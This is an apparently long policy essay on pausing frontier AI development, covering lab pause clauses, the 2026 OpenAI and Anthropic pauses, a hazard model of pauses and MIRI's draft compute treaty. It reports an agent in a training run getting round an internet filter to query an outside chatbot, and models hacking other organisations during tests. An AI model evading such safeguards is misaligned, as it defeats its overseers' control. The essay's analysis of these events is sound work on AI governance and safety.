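Pace's example resembles AI more closely in one important way, which is that the second army creates the same danger as the first. A badly aligned superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as somebody built it, whereas a nuclear arsenal can sit unused for decades and Ukraine's army doesn't risk killing everyone on Earth. Alexander estimates that even a good Plan C leaves roughly a 10% chance of disaster. But Pace's example includes a government strong enough to arrest both armies, and Plan C is for a world in which nobody has that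 power over the AI companies. Pace argues well that governments and the public shouldn't reward the more careful racer, but that doesn't settle what the racer should do when no government will act.

A respected company may also make the race look more acceptable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincere but argued that the company's work "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the problem, though he would have preferred that nobody was moving towards superintelligence.

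The argument that someone worse would take your place is at best a partial defence, and it works only for people who would behave differently from their replacements. A frontier lab that relies on it has to be willing to hold back when a less careful company would not.

### Pause clauses in company policies

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training on its own if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

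The new condition fits the argument for taking part, because a company that stops when a rival is close behind may just lose its place. But it also removes the obligation when competition is fiercest and companies are most tempted to cut corners. Because American labs are so close together, Anthropic may rarely have a large enough lead for the obligation to apply.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez's paraphrase, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," is a little unfair, since OpenAI also promised to announce any such change, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Still, one careless company could give every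 other company with such a clause a reason to lower its standards.

A defender of these clauses could say that an unconditional pledge is worthless if the company would abandon it under pressure. That is a fair argument for companies being honest about what they will do. It also means that outsiders have to judge the labs more by their conduct than by their policies.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work in 2026, although their policies left them plenty of room not to.

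| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Cost | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Work with other models | No figure published | Anthropic also paused some risky training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models | A "real competitive cost", with no figure | Google announced a new frontier model within a week |
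| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model until January | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed limits for the industry, not a delay of its own |

In August, after the Hugging Face intrusion and signs that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks. It used the time to improve security and run more tests. OpenAI moved most of the computing freed from Astra-class models to other models, so it lost a few weeks on its best models while much of its other work continued. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run resumed.

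In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, but it had its own reason to act, because its models had also broken into other organisations during tests.

OpenAI's September pause sounded broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got round an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it browse the web or execute programs, for example. The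 wording leaves unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities. If it does, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, which needs no tools.

OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. 9to5Google reported that Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, so Google evidently did not hold back in response.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

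Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case, because Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. The company had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei, who opposes pausing AI development, calls this a delay, but StanislavKrym (2026) more plainly calls it a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

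Anthropic did more than postpone one training run. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones.

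According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale capability research continued and would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. But if Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimates, it is giving up as much progress in six weeks as it would have made in 12 at the old pace.

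WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay. This counts against the idea that investors would immediately abandon any company that slowed down, but it doesn't show that they welcomed the delay. Newly listed shares can jump for many reasons, and Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. Its share price had fallen below the $83 offer price only the week before.

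These are only three pauses, by two companies, within about four months. The companies chose what to disclose about them, so outsiders can't easily tell how much work stopped, or whether a training run would have started on time without the pause. Embedded evaluators could eventually check such claims, if the labs let them see enough and publish what they find.

The pauses also provide little evidence about Irving's proposal. OpenAI was dealing with its own security failures, and Anthropic's delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, whatever its rivals do. To test whether one company can persuade others to stop, it would have to tell them in advance what would count as following its example, how long it would wait, and what it would do if they refused.

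## What a delay would achieve

Even if one company's pause persuaded all the others to join, the extra time would be useful only if it made AI safer. The argument that it would has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety knowledge grows during a delay.
2. It grows faster than the means of building dangerous systems.
3. Developers use it.
4. So a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Premise 1 is easy to accept in a weak form, since researchers with more time will presumably learn something. The other two are harder to accept, because chips and training methods also improve during a delay, and developers under commercial pressure may ignore what they have learnt. OpenAI, for example, released Astra even though its testers could not tell whether it was safe.

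### What the time is for

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express, he says the time could be used for "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and more testing and evaluation. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the option of giving society more time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

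A few months could make a real difference to the quicker parts of this work, such as securing servers and testing models for longer, which companies already know how to do. Nobody knows how long it would take to find a way of checking a system's aims. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, so extra staff can't speed it up. If it needs 20 years, a two-year delay would cover a tenth of the work, unless AI speeds up the steps.

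In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks developers can build AI safely. He describes Amodei's position as an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which good practice and moderate caution are enough. A delay of a year or two is plausibly enough time to improve practice, but it could easily be too short if alignment requires a scientific discovery that nobody knows how to make.

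A single delay may also end too soon. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that developers need enough time at each stage. A lab that spent a year making one model safe might need another year for the next.

### Overhang

Overhang is unused potential that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. Suppose companies stop developing more capable models for a year, but chip factories keep running and the companies' compute doubles every six months. After a year they have four times as much. Research probably speeds up by less than that, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, it doubles.

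Under these assumptions, a project that would have taken 18 months without the pause takes about 11 months after it. The one-year pause therefore delays the finished system by only about five months. Researchers get 12 extra months to study the models that existed when development stopped, but seven fewer months to study the stronger models that appear later, which may be more informative.

If a pause covers only large training runs, companies can keep improving their methods in small experiments and use all the improvements when the pause ends. But a pause might discourage investment in new chips, which would reduce the overhang. Governments could cap compute, or limit how much of it companies may use for capability research after the pause.

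### A model of pausing

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how such a pause would affect the risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. The model covers the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 75% is far above the 5–10% that AI researchers typically give in surveys.

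The model works with a hazard rate, λ, which is roughly the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now:

λ = (*h* + *k* × *f*) × e^(−*S*)

- *h* is the state hazard, the danger per month of operating a model of a given capability.
- *k* is the step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained.
- *f* is the speed at which capability rises, so *k* × *f* is the danger per month from moving to stronger models.
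- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−*S*) is the fraction of the danger that remains. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

Both *h* and *k* depend on how capable the model is. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

During a pause *f* is zero, so the step hazard disappears, but people are still exposed to the models they already have. Suppose a lab pauses for 12 months at the start of the period, with its compute fixed, and then resumes its original path. Each month of safety research adds 0.086 to *S*, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. After 12 months, about 36% of the later hazard remains, which is 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. *H* is then 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

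With fixed compute, a pause can only add exposure if the researchers learn nothing from it. The later hazard stays at 1.386, and the lab spends an extra year exposed to a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. This adds 0.028 to *H* and raises the chance of catastrophe to 75.7%.

The fall to 40% is not evidence that a pause would work. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside risk assessment could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. The same formulas give very different results for other levels of productivity, if the risk without a pause is still 75%:

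| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's figure | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| One tenth | 72% |
| Half | 57% |
| The same | 40% |
| Double | 17% |

Nobody has measured this productivity, so the model can't establish premise 1. It also assumes premise 3, because in the model new knowledge automatically protects every later AI system.

#### How growing compute can reverse the result

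If compute keeps growing, even a pause in which the lab learns nothing can lower the risk in Gan's model. The lab resumes with more compute and passes through the later stages faster, so it spends less time operating dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to *H* while the lab waits, but the faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. A 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab spends that year with a much more dangerous model.

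This is surprising because people usually cite overhang as a reason not to pause. The result depends on assuming that a step is equally dangerous however quickly a lab takes it. But testers have less time between models when progress is fast, so each step could well become more dangerous. Gan accepts that faster catch-up could then add risk. The five-point gain therefore shows that overhang isn't necessarily harmful, but it is a poor reason to want overhang.

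In the model, slowing down without stopping helps only if researchers make good use of the extra time. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research from 50% to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model. Making the lab do its research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a similar but much shorter lag.

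### Limiting the risk and the delay together

A government might promise to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and not to delay development so long that a rival takes the lead. Gan shows it may be unable to do both. In his example, the combined risk from three companies must stay below 0.0492 a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Even if the lab used all its compute for safety, each halving would take about three months, and the work would take at least 17 months. The lab has 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. It could therefore succeed only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If research were half as productive, the lab could not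 keep both promises under any rule.

Gan proposes that the lab spend the first year entirely on safety and then repeat its original path of development. By then compute has quadrupled, so the lab can match its original research speed with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for more safety research. This turns the overhang into a benefit, but only because a rule stops the lab from using the extra compute to go faster.

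The plan fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers would also have no service for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine companies or their investors agreeing to that. If the government were sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, the initial stop could be as short as seven and a half months, and customers would get about 39% of the compute afterwards.

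A monthly ceiling can also be less strict than it sounds. If a lab's hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. His plan carries much less risk because the hazard is below the ceiling for most of the period.

### When to pause

An early pause protects people during more of the later development, but researchers have weaker models to study. A late pause gives them stronger models, but it may come after people have lost control. For a lab that resumes its original path, Gan calculates the value of a short pause, per month, as

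*v* = *m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the hazard per month of standing still. At the start, *v* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the lab advances, because less danger remains to prevent and the current model becomes more dangerous. At month 15.9 it reaches zero, and pausing after that does more harm than good. By the end of the period, a month spent merely operating the final model would carry a risk of over 40%.

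Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from weak models might not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research compute to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
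| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last case. An immediate pause there would leave a 30% risk, and waiting for the ideal moment would lower it by only three percentage points. Missing that moment could raise the risk by far more. In the model, capability passes its halfway point at month 15, three months before the end, so a government that waited until AI seemed halfway to the danger could be almost out of time.

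These results don't show that companies should pause today, because month 0 is when AI has fully automated software engineering, and an earlier pause would leave researchers with even weaker models. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause would also make more sense if stronger models made safety research much more than three times as productive, which is the highest figure in the table. The case for starting early is partly practical, since governments need time to agree on a pause and may recognise the right moment only after it has passed.

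### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

*The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would require, says that a lab's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. It treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps the top priority for now, subject to strict safety constraints. Critics of a pause also point out that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study, so they mostly worked on theory and ran small experiments.

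During a pause, researchers could still study the best existing models, which are far more useful than anything they had in 2020. Amodei himself has described current models as an "almost endless gold mine". If researchers have barely begun to learn from these models, they can make progress for some time without stronger ones.

Researchers might eventually run short of useful experiments. A tool for finding hidden aims may work on today's models but fail on one that can hide its aims from the tool. Researchers can prepare by training models to conceal something, but they can't be sure that a much more capable system would use the same methods. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much of what they learn from today's models would apply to later ones. In Gan's model, an immediate pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points when all of that knowledge carries over, and by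 44 when half of it loses its value. Poor transfer therefore weakens the case for an early pause but doesn't eliminate it, as long as some of the knowledge still applies.

A strict pause could also unintentionally stop alignment work that makes models more capable. If regulators exempt too much of this work, capabilities will keep advancing under the label of alignment, but exempting too little weakens premise 1.

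### Whether a pause would become permanent

Some people fear that a pause would never end. Investors might move their money elsewhere, skilled staff might leave, and an agency set up to restrict AI might keep finding reasons to extend the pause. An endless pause would cause the deaths that a shorter one would, and it would also permanently deprive people of the benefits of superintelligence.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replies that people would not forget a technology this valuable. She seems right that the knowledge would survive, since thousands of engineers know how to train large models. Companies would also have good reason to resume when the rules allowed it. Lost investment is therefore unlikely to cause permanent stagnation, though it could make the delay longer than planned.

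Entrenched regulation is a more serious worry, because a society can forbid something it still knows how to do. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force 50 years later. But in 1974 molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the research resumed after they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following February. The biologists had a manageable safety problem and a reason to want the pause to end. Powerful companies would press for an end to a pause on AI, but the safety problem might be much harder.

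The design of the pause could reduce the danger. In Astral Codex Ten's imaginary debate, the supporter suggests red lines that would start a pause and green lines that would end it, depending on which control methods researchers had developed. The supporter admits that such a pause might still turn into a more extreme rejection of technology. Clear green lines would help, but nobody can yet define a test that proves a superintelligence safe, and a fixed end date could arrive before researchers had made any progress.

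How much the fear of a permanent halt should count depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose it reduces that risk from 20% to 15%. Even if a permanent halt were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile if the chance that it never ends is below 1 − 0.80/0.85, or about 6%. Almost anyone who accepts these figures should tolerate a higher chance, because after a permanent halt people would still be alive and a later generation could change its mind. Someone who thinks a pause would barely reduce the risk has much more reason to worry that it would never end.

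### Whether less careful developers would take the lead

A delay could make careful developers' systems safer but still increase the overall risk if it let a careless developer finish first. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk if a careful developer builds it and a 30% risk if a careless one does, and the careful developer has an 80% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is then 22%. If a delay halves the careful developer's risk to 10%, it lowers the overall risk as long as the careless developer's chance of finishing first, initially 20%, stays below 60%. If the delay only reduces the careful developer's risk to 18%, that chance must stay below about 33%.

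Gan cites AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Amodei wants the United States to widen the lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks could leave more room to negotiate limits later. That timetable is hard to reconcile with his warning that misaligned agents could cause enormous damage within six to 12 months.

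If rules slow down only a country's leading labs, its smaller companies can use the time to catch up, and more companies may be competing at the frontier when the pause ends. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rules to any company whose AI reaches a certain level of capability. Careful developers could also publish what they learn about safety, which would reduce the danger from a careless rival willing to use it.

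### How anyone would know that a delay had worked

The absence of a catastrophe after a delay would be little evidence that the delay had worked. If it reduced the risk from 5% to 2%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise only from 95% to 98%, so people would probably have survived either way. To judge the delay, they would need to test the premises behind it directly.

For premise 1, researchers would have to measure how much their work reduces danger, the number missing from Gan's model. They could plant hidden flaws in models and ask independent teams to find them, before the delay and again at the end. They could also develop their methods on weaker models and then try them on the strongest existing ones to see whether the methods carry over. Better scores would be encouraging, but methods that catch planted flaws could still miss flaws that nobody expected.

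Premise 2 requires a comparison with the growth of capability, including chips in storage, better training methods and rivals' progress. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI's perplexity scores would help track some of its models, but they would not cover unused chips or most of what happens at other companies.

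Premise 3 is the easiest to check. Embedded evaluators could record which new safety methods a lab adopted, what they cost, and whether the lab ever held back a model because of what those methods revealed. Governments and labs would have to choose these measures and the results they hoped for before the delay began. Otherwise companies eager to resume and opponents of AI could each pick the scores that supported their case.

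## Whether a halt could be agreed and enforced

A delay can only help if developers comply with it. Roussel and colleagues treat verification as a separate obstacle from national self-interest, because two governments could both gain from a moratorium and still reject it if neither could check that the other was complying. Most detailed proposals for a halt would have governments check by counting chips.

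### Why most schemes regulate compute

Developers need training methods, data and chips to build a frontier model. Anyone can copy methods and data over the internet, but very few companies can make the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, describes how narrow the supply chain is. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

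Large training runs also need large sites. In a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

China is widening the supply chain. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes tighter export controls, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could count Huawei's chips at the factory, as they could any other company's. But Huawei's production would make it much harder for other countries to impose a halt on China by cutting off its chip supply.

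### How the draft treaty would work

An Executive Council would run MIRI's treaty and make decisions by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

Each country that joined the treaty would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI had that ability, so the treaty assumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to show that someone had broken a limit, which avoids much of the difficulty of defining what is banned.

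The limits depend on how many computing operations a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek used about three times as many operations as it allows to train its 2024 model, V3.

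Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in a site it had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen of these chips could carry out 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories to track new chips from the start.

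Next, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also restrict the cables between chips, because training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running it does. If inspectors couldn't verify how some chips were being used, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure remote monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away.

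The treaty would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on training across scattered sites. People could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and monitor where they work, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

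#### States outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore encourages others to join by letting members buy AI chips and denying them to everyone else.

If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first.

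The drafters cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents, but Iran did not have nuclear weapons. Bombing data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the two most important members would mostly have to rely on each other's wish to comply. Another weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection needs the Executive Council's consensus, which apparently lets either country block an inspection of its own sites. The other would still have its spies and satellites, and would probably take a refusal as a sign of cheating.

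### Efficiency gains

A fixed limit on compute becomes less protective as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months). The table shows what would happen if MIRI's limits stayed fixed and this progress continued.

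| Required compute halves every | After five years, 10²⁴ operations achieve what now takes | One chip can do the work of 16 after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4 × 10²⁷ | 20 months |
| 8 months | 2 × 10²⁶ | 32 months |
| 14 months | 2 × 10²⁵ | 56 months |

In five years' time, a legal training run would be equivalent to one about the size of GPT-4's in the slowest case, and to one about 200 times as large in the fastest. This range may be too narrow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that most past gains came from techniques that help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a ceiling that kept runs small would also prevent some of the gains.

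The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. But within a few years it might have to monitor single chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would work and say it would be morally undesirable.

Their main answer is the ban on research. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of the central estimate, one chip would take about 27 years to match today's 16. A single discovery could still shorten that time. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, which would reduce 16 chips to about two. So the treaty could last for decades only if the research ban worked, and the ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

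Advances in AI have made this problem worse since MIRI published the draft. In August 2025 the drafters thought that existing models could contribute little to AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let people run the models freely. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would also need to control how people used it. METR's finding that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that models are close to that point and may already have passed it. Inspectors might now have to read what people type to a model to check whether anyone is asking it to invent better training methods.

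### Scattered training and secret projects

A developer could try to stay below the limits by spreading a training run over many small sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents, with eight H100s in each machine. By the usual estimate, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations. It would have needed approval under MIRI's treaty, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. But an inspector who found one of the machines would have seen a legal number of chips.

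Four groups of 16 H100 chips, together worth about $2 million, could reach the treaty's ceiling in six months if the connections between them didn't slow them down. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 2,000 such groups running for a year, which would be very hard to organise in secret. Training split across small groups of chips is therefore a small danger with today's methods, but would become a large one if those methods became a thousand times as efficient.

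A government could hide more than a private group could. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips. In a year, such a site could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than OpenAI used for GPT-4 by outside estimates. That is thirty times the treaty's ceiling, though too little to produce a frontier model by the standards of late 2026. The drafters want governments to track down existing chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on how many remain hidden. If a country with a million chips declared 99% of them, 10,000 would still be undeclared.

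The drafters combine several methods of detection. A secret project needs staff, electricity and chips, any of which could reveal it, and its own employees might report it because they fear superintelligence. The drafters accept that detection may fail. Leaders might then have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

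### The cost to civil liberties

Restricting research would affect far more people than inspecting data centres. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, by the drafters' estimate, and around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials would need to track where many of them worked and on what, possibly for decades. The technical body could also change the definition of restricted research, so a scientist might not know whether next year's project would be legal.

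In the United States, such a ban would face a constitutional challenge. Since 1946 the law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this doctrine violates free speech. The government also restricted encryption as a military technology until 1996. Encryption now protects online banking, which shows how much a research ban can hold back if officials misjudge what the research is for.

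Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. They want the restrictions to be narrow and expect funding and publication rules to deter most scientists, who want to obey the law. They also argue that the current race carries a much greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who expects a controllable superintelligence soon, but a weaker one to someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, since the surveillance would begin immediately.

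### What earlier restraints show

The drafters cite many earlier treaties but acknowledge that these show only that governments can agree to something similar, not that such an agreement would work for AI.

**Recombinant DNA.** Molecular biologists began a pause in 1974 and ended it at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. As with AI, the people who developed the technology raised the alarm before any disaster and didn't know how great the danger was. The guidelines they agreed on banned some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. But the field was small and depended mostly on public money, so funders could enforce the rules. The first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976. The biologists also gave up little, because the pause lasted less than a year.

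**Human cloning.** Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a human baby. Many countries ban it. The lack of known cases is encouraging, because a small clinic could try it in secret. However, cloning people wouldn't win a war or make a large company much money, and most people find the idea repellent. A related taboo failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. China imprisoned him and the damage was limited, but a single violation of a halt on AI could be enough to create a superintelligence.

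**Nuclear tests.** Test bans restrained a technology of enormous military value. The first, in 1963, left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those to 150 kilotons, a numerical ceiling rather like MIRI's. A later treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, but between 1999 and 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a weapon. AI training would be harder to monitor, because instruments can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres away but a training run produces no such signal. A kiloton is also a fixed amount of explosive power, whereas the same amount of computation can train more capable AI as methods improve. The test bans also let countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them.

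**Biological weapons.** The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learnt how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. AI chips are easier to count than microbes, so a treaty on compute could be much easier to verify. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building. The Soviet case suggests that whistleblowers may take many years to appear.

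None of these restrained a technology with comparable commercial and military value. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably comes closest, since it lets countries sell and use nuclear power while inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities for signs of weapons work. It has kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Even one such failure would defeat the purpose of a treaty on superintelligence. Such a treaty would also threaten far more money than the nuclear one did. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027.

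### Where politics stood in early December 2026

No federal law in the United States limited how capable an AI system may be. Of the main measures that politicians had agreed or proposed, only one would halt American development:

| Measure | Status | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed in September, voluntary | No limit, only internal controls and outside auditing |
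| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Announced in September | No limit, only warnings and talks |
| Three chip-control bills | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law | Would slow China's development |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft | Would set minimum safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Would pause large-scale development and ban superintelligence |

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation.

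Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents to it, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither restricts anything, but MIRI lists a hotline among the steps governments could take immediately, and its staged plan for reaching the full treaty starts with measures that build confidence. The United States and China, the treaty's two indispensable members, could also use the dialogue to begin negotiating.

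#### The chip bills

Congress was closest to acting on chip exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as capable, to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, including by Dutch and Japanese companies. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or checking inventories.

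The Commerce Department had already acted on a related loophole. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

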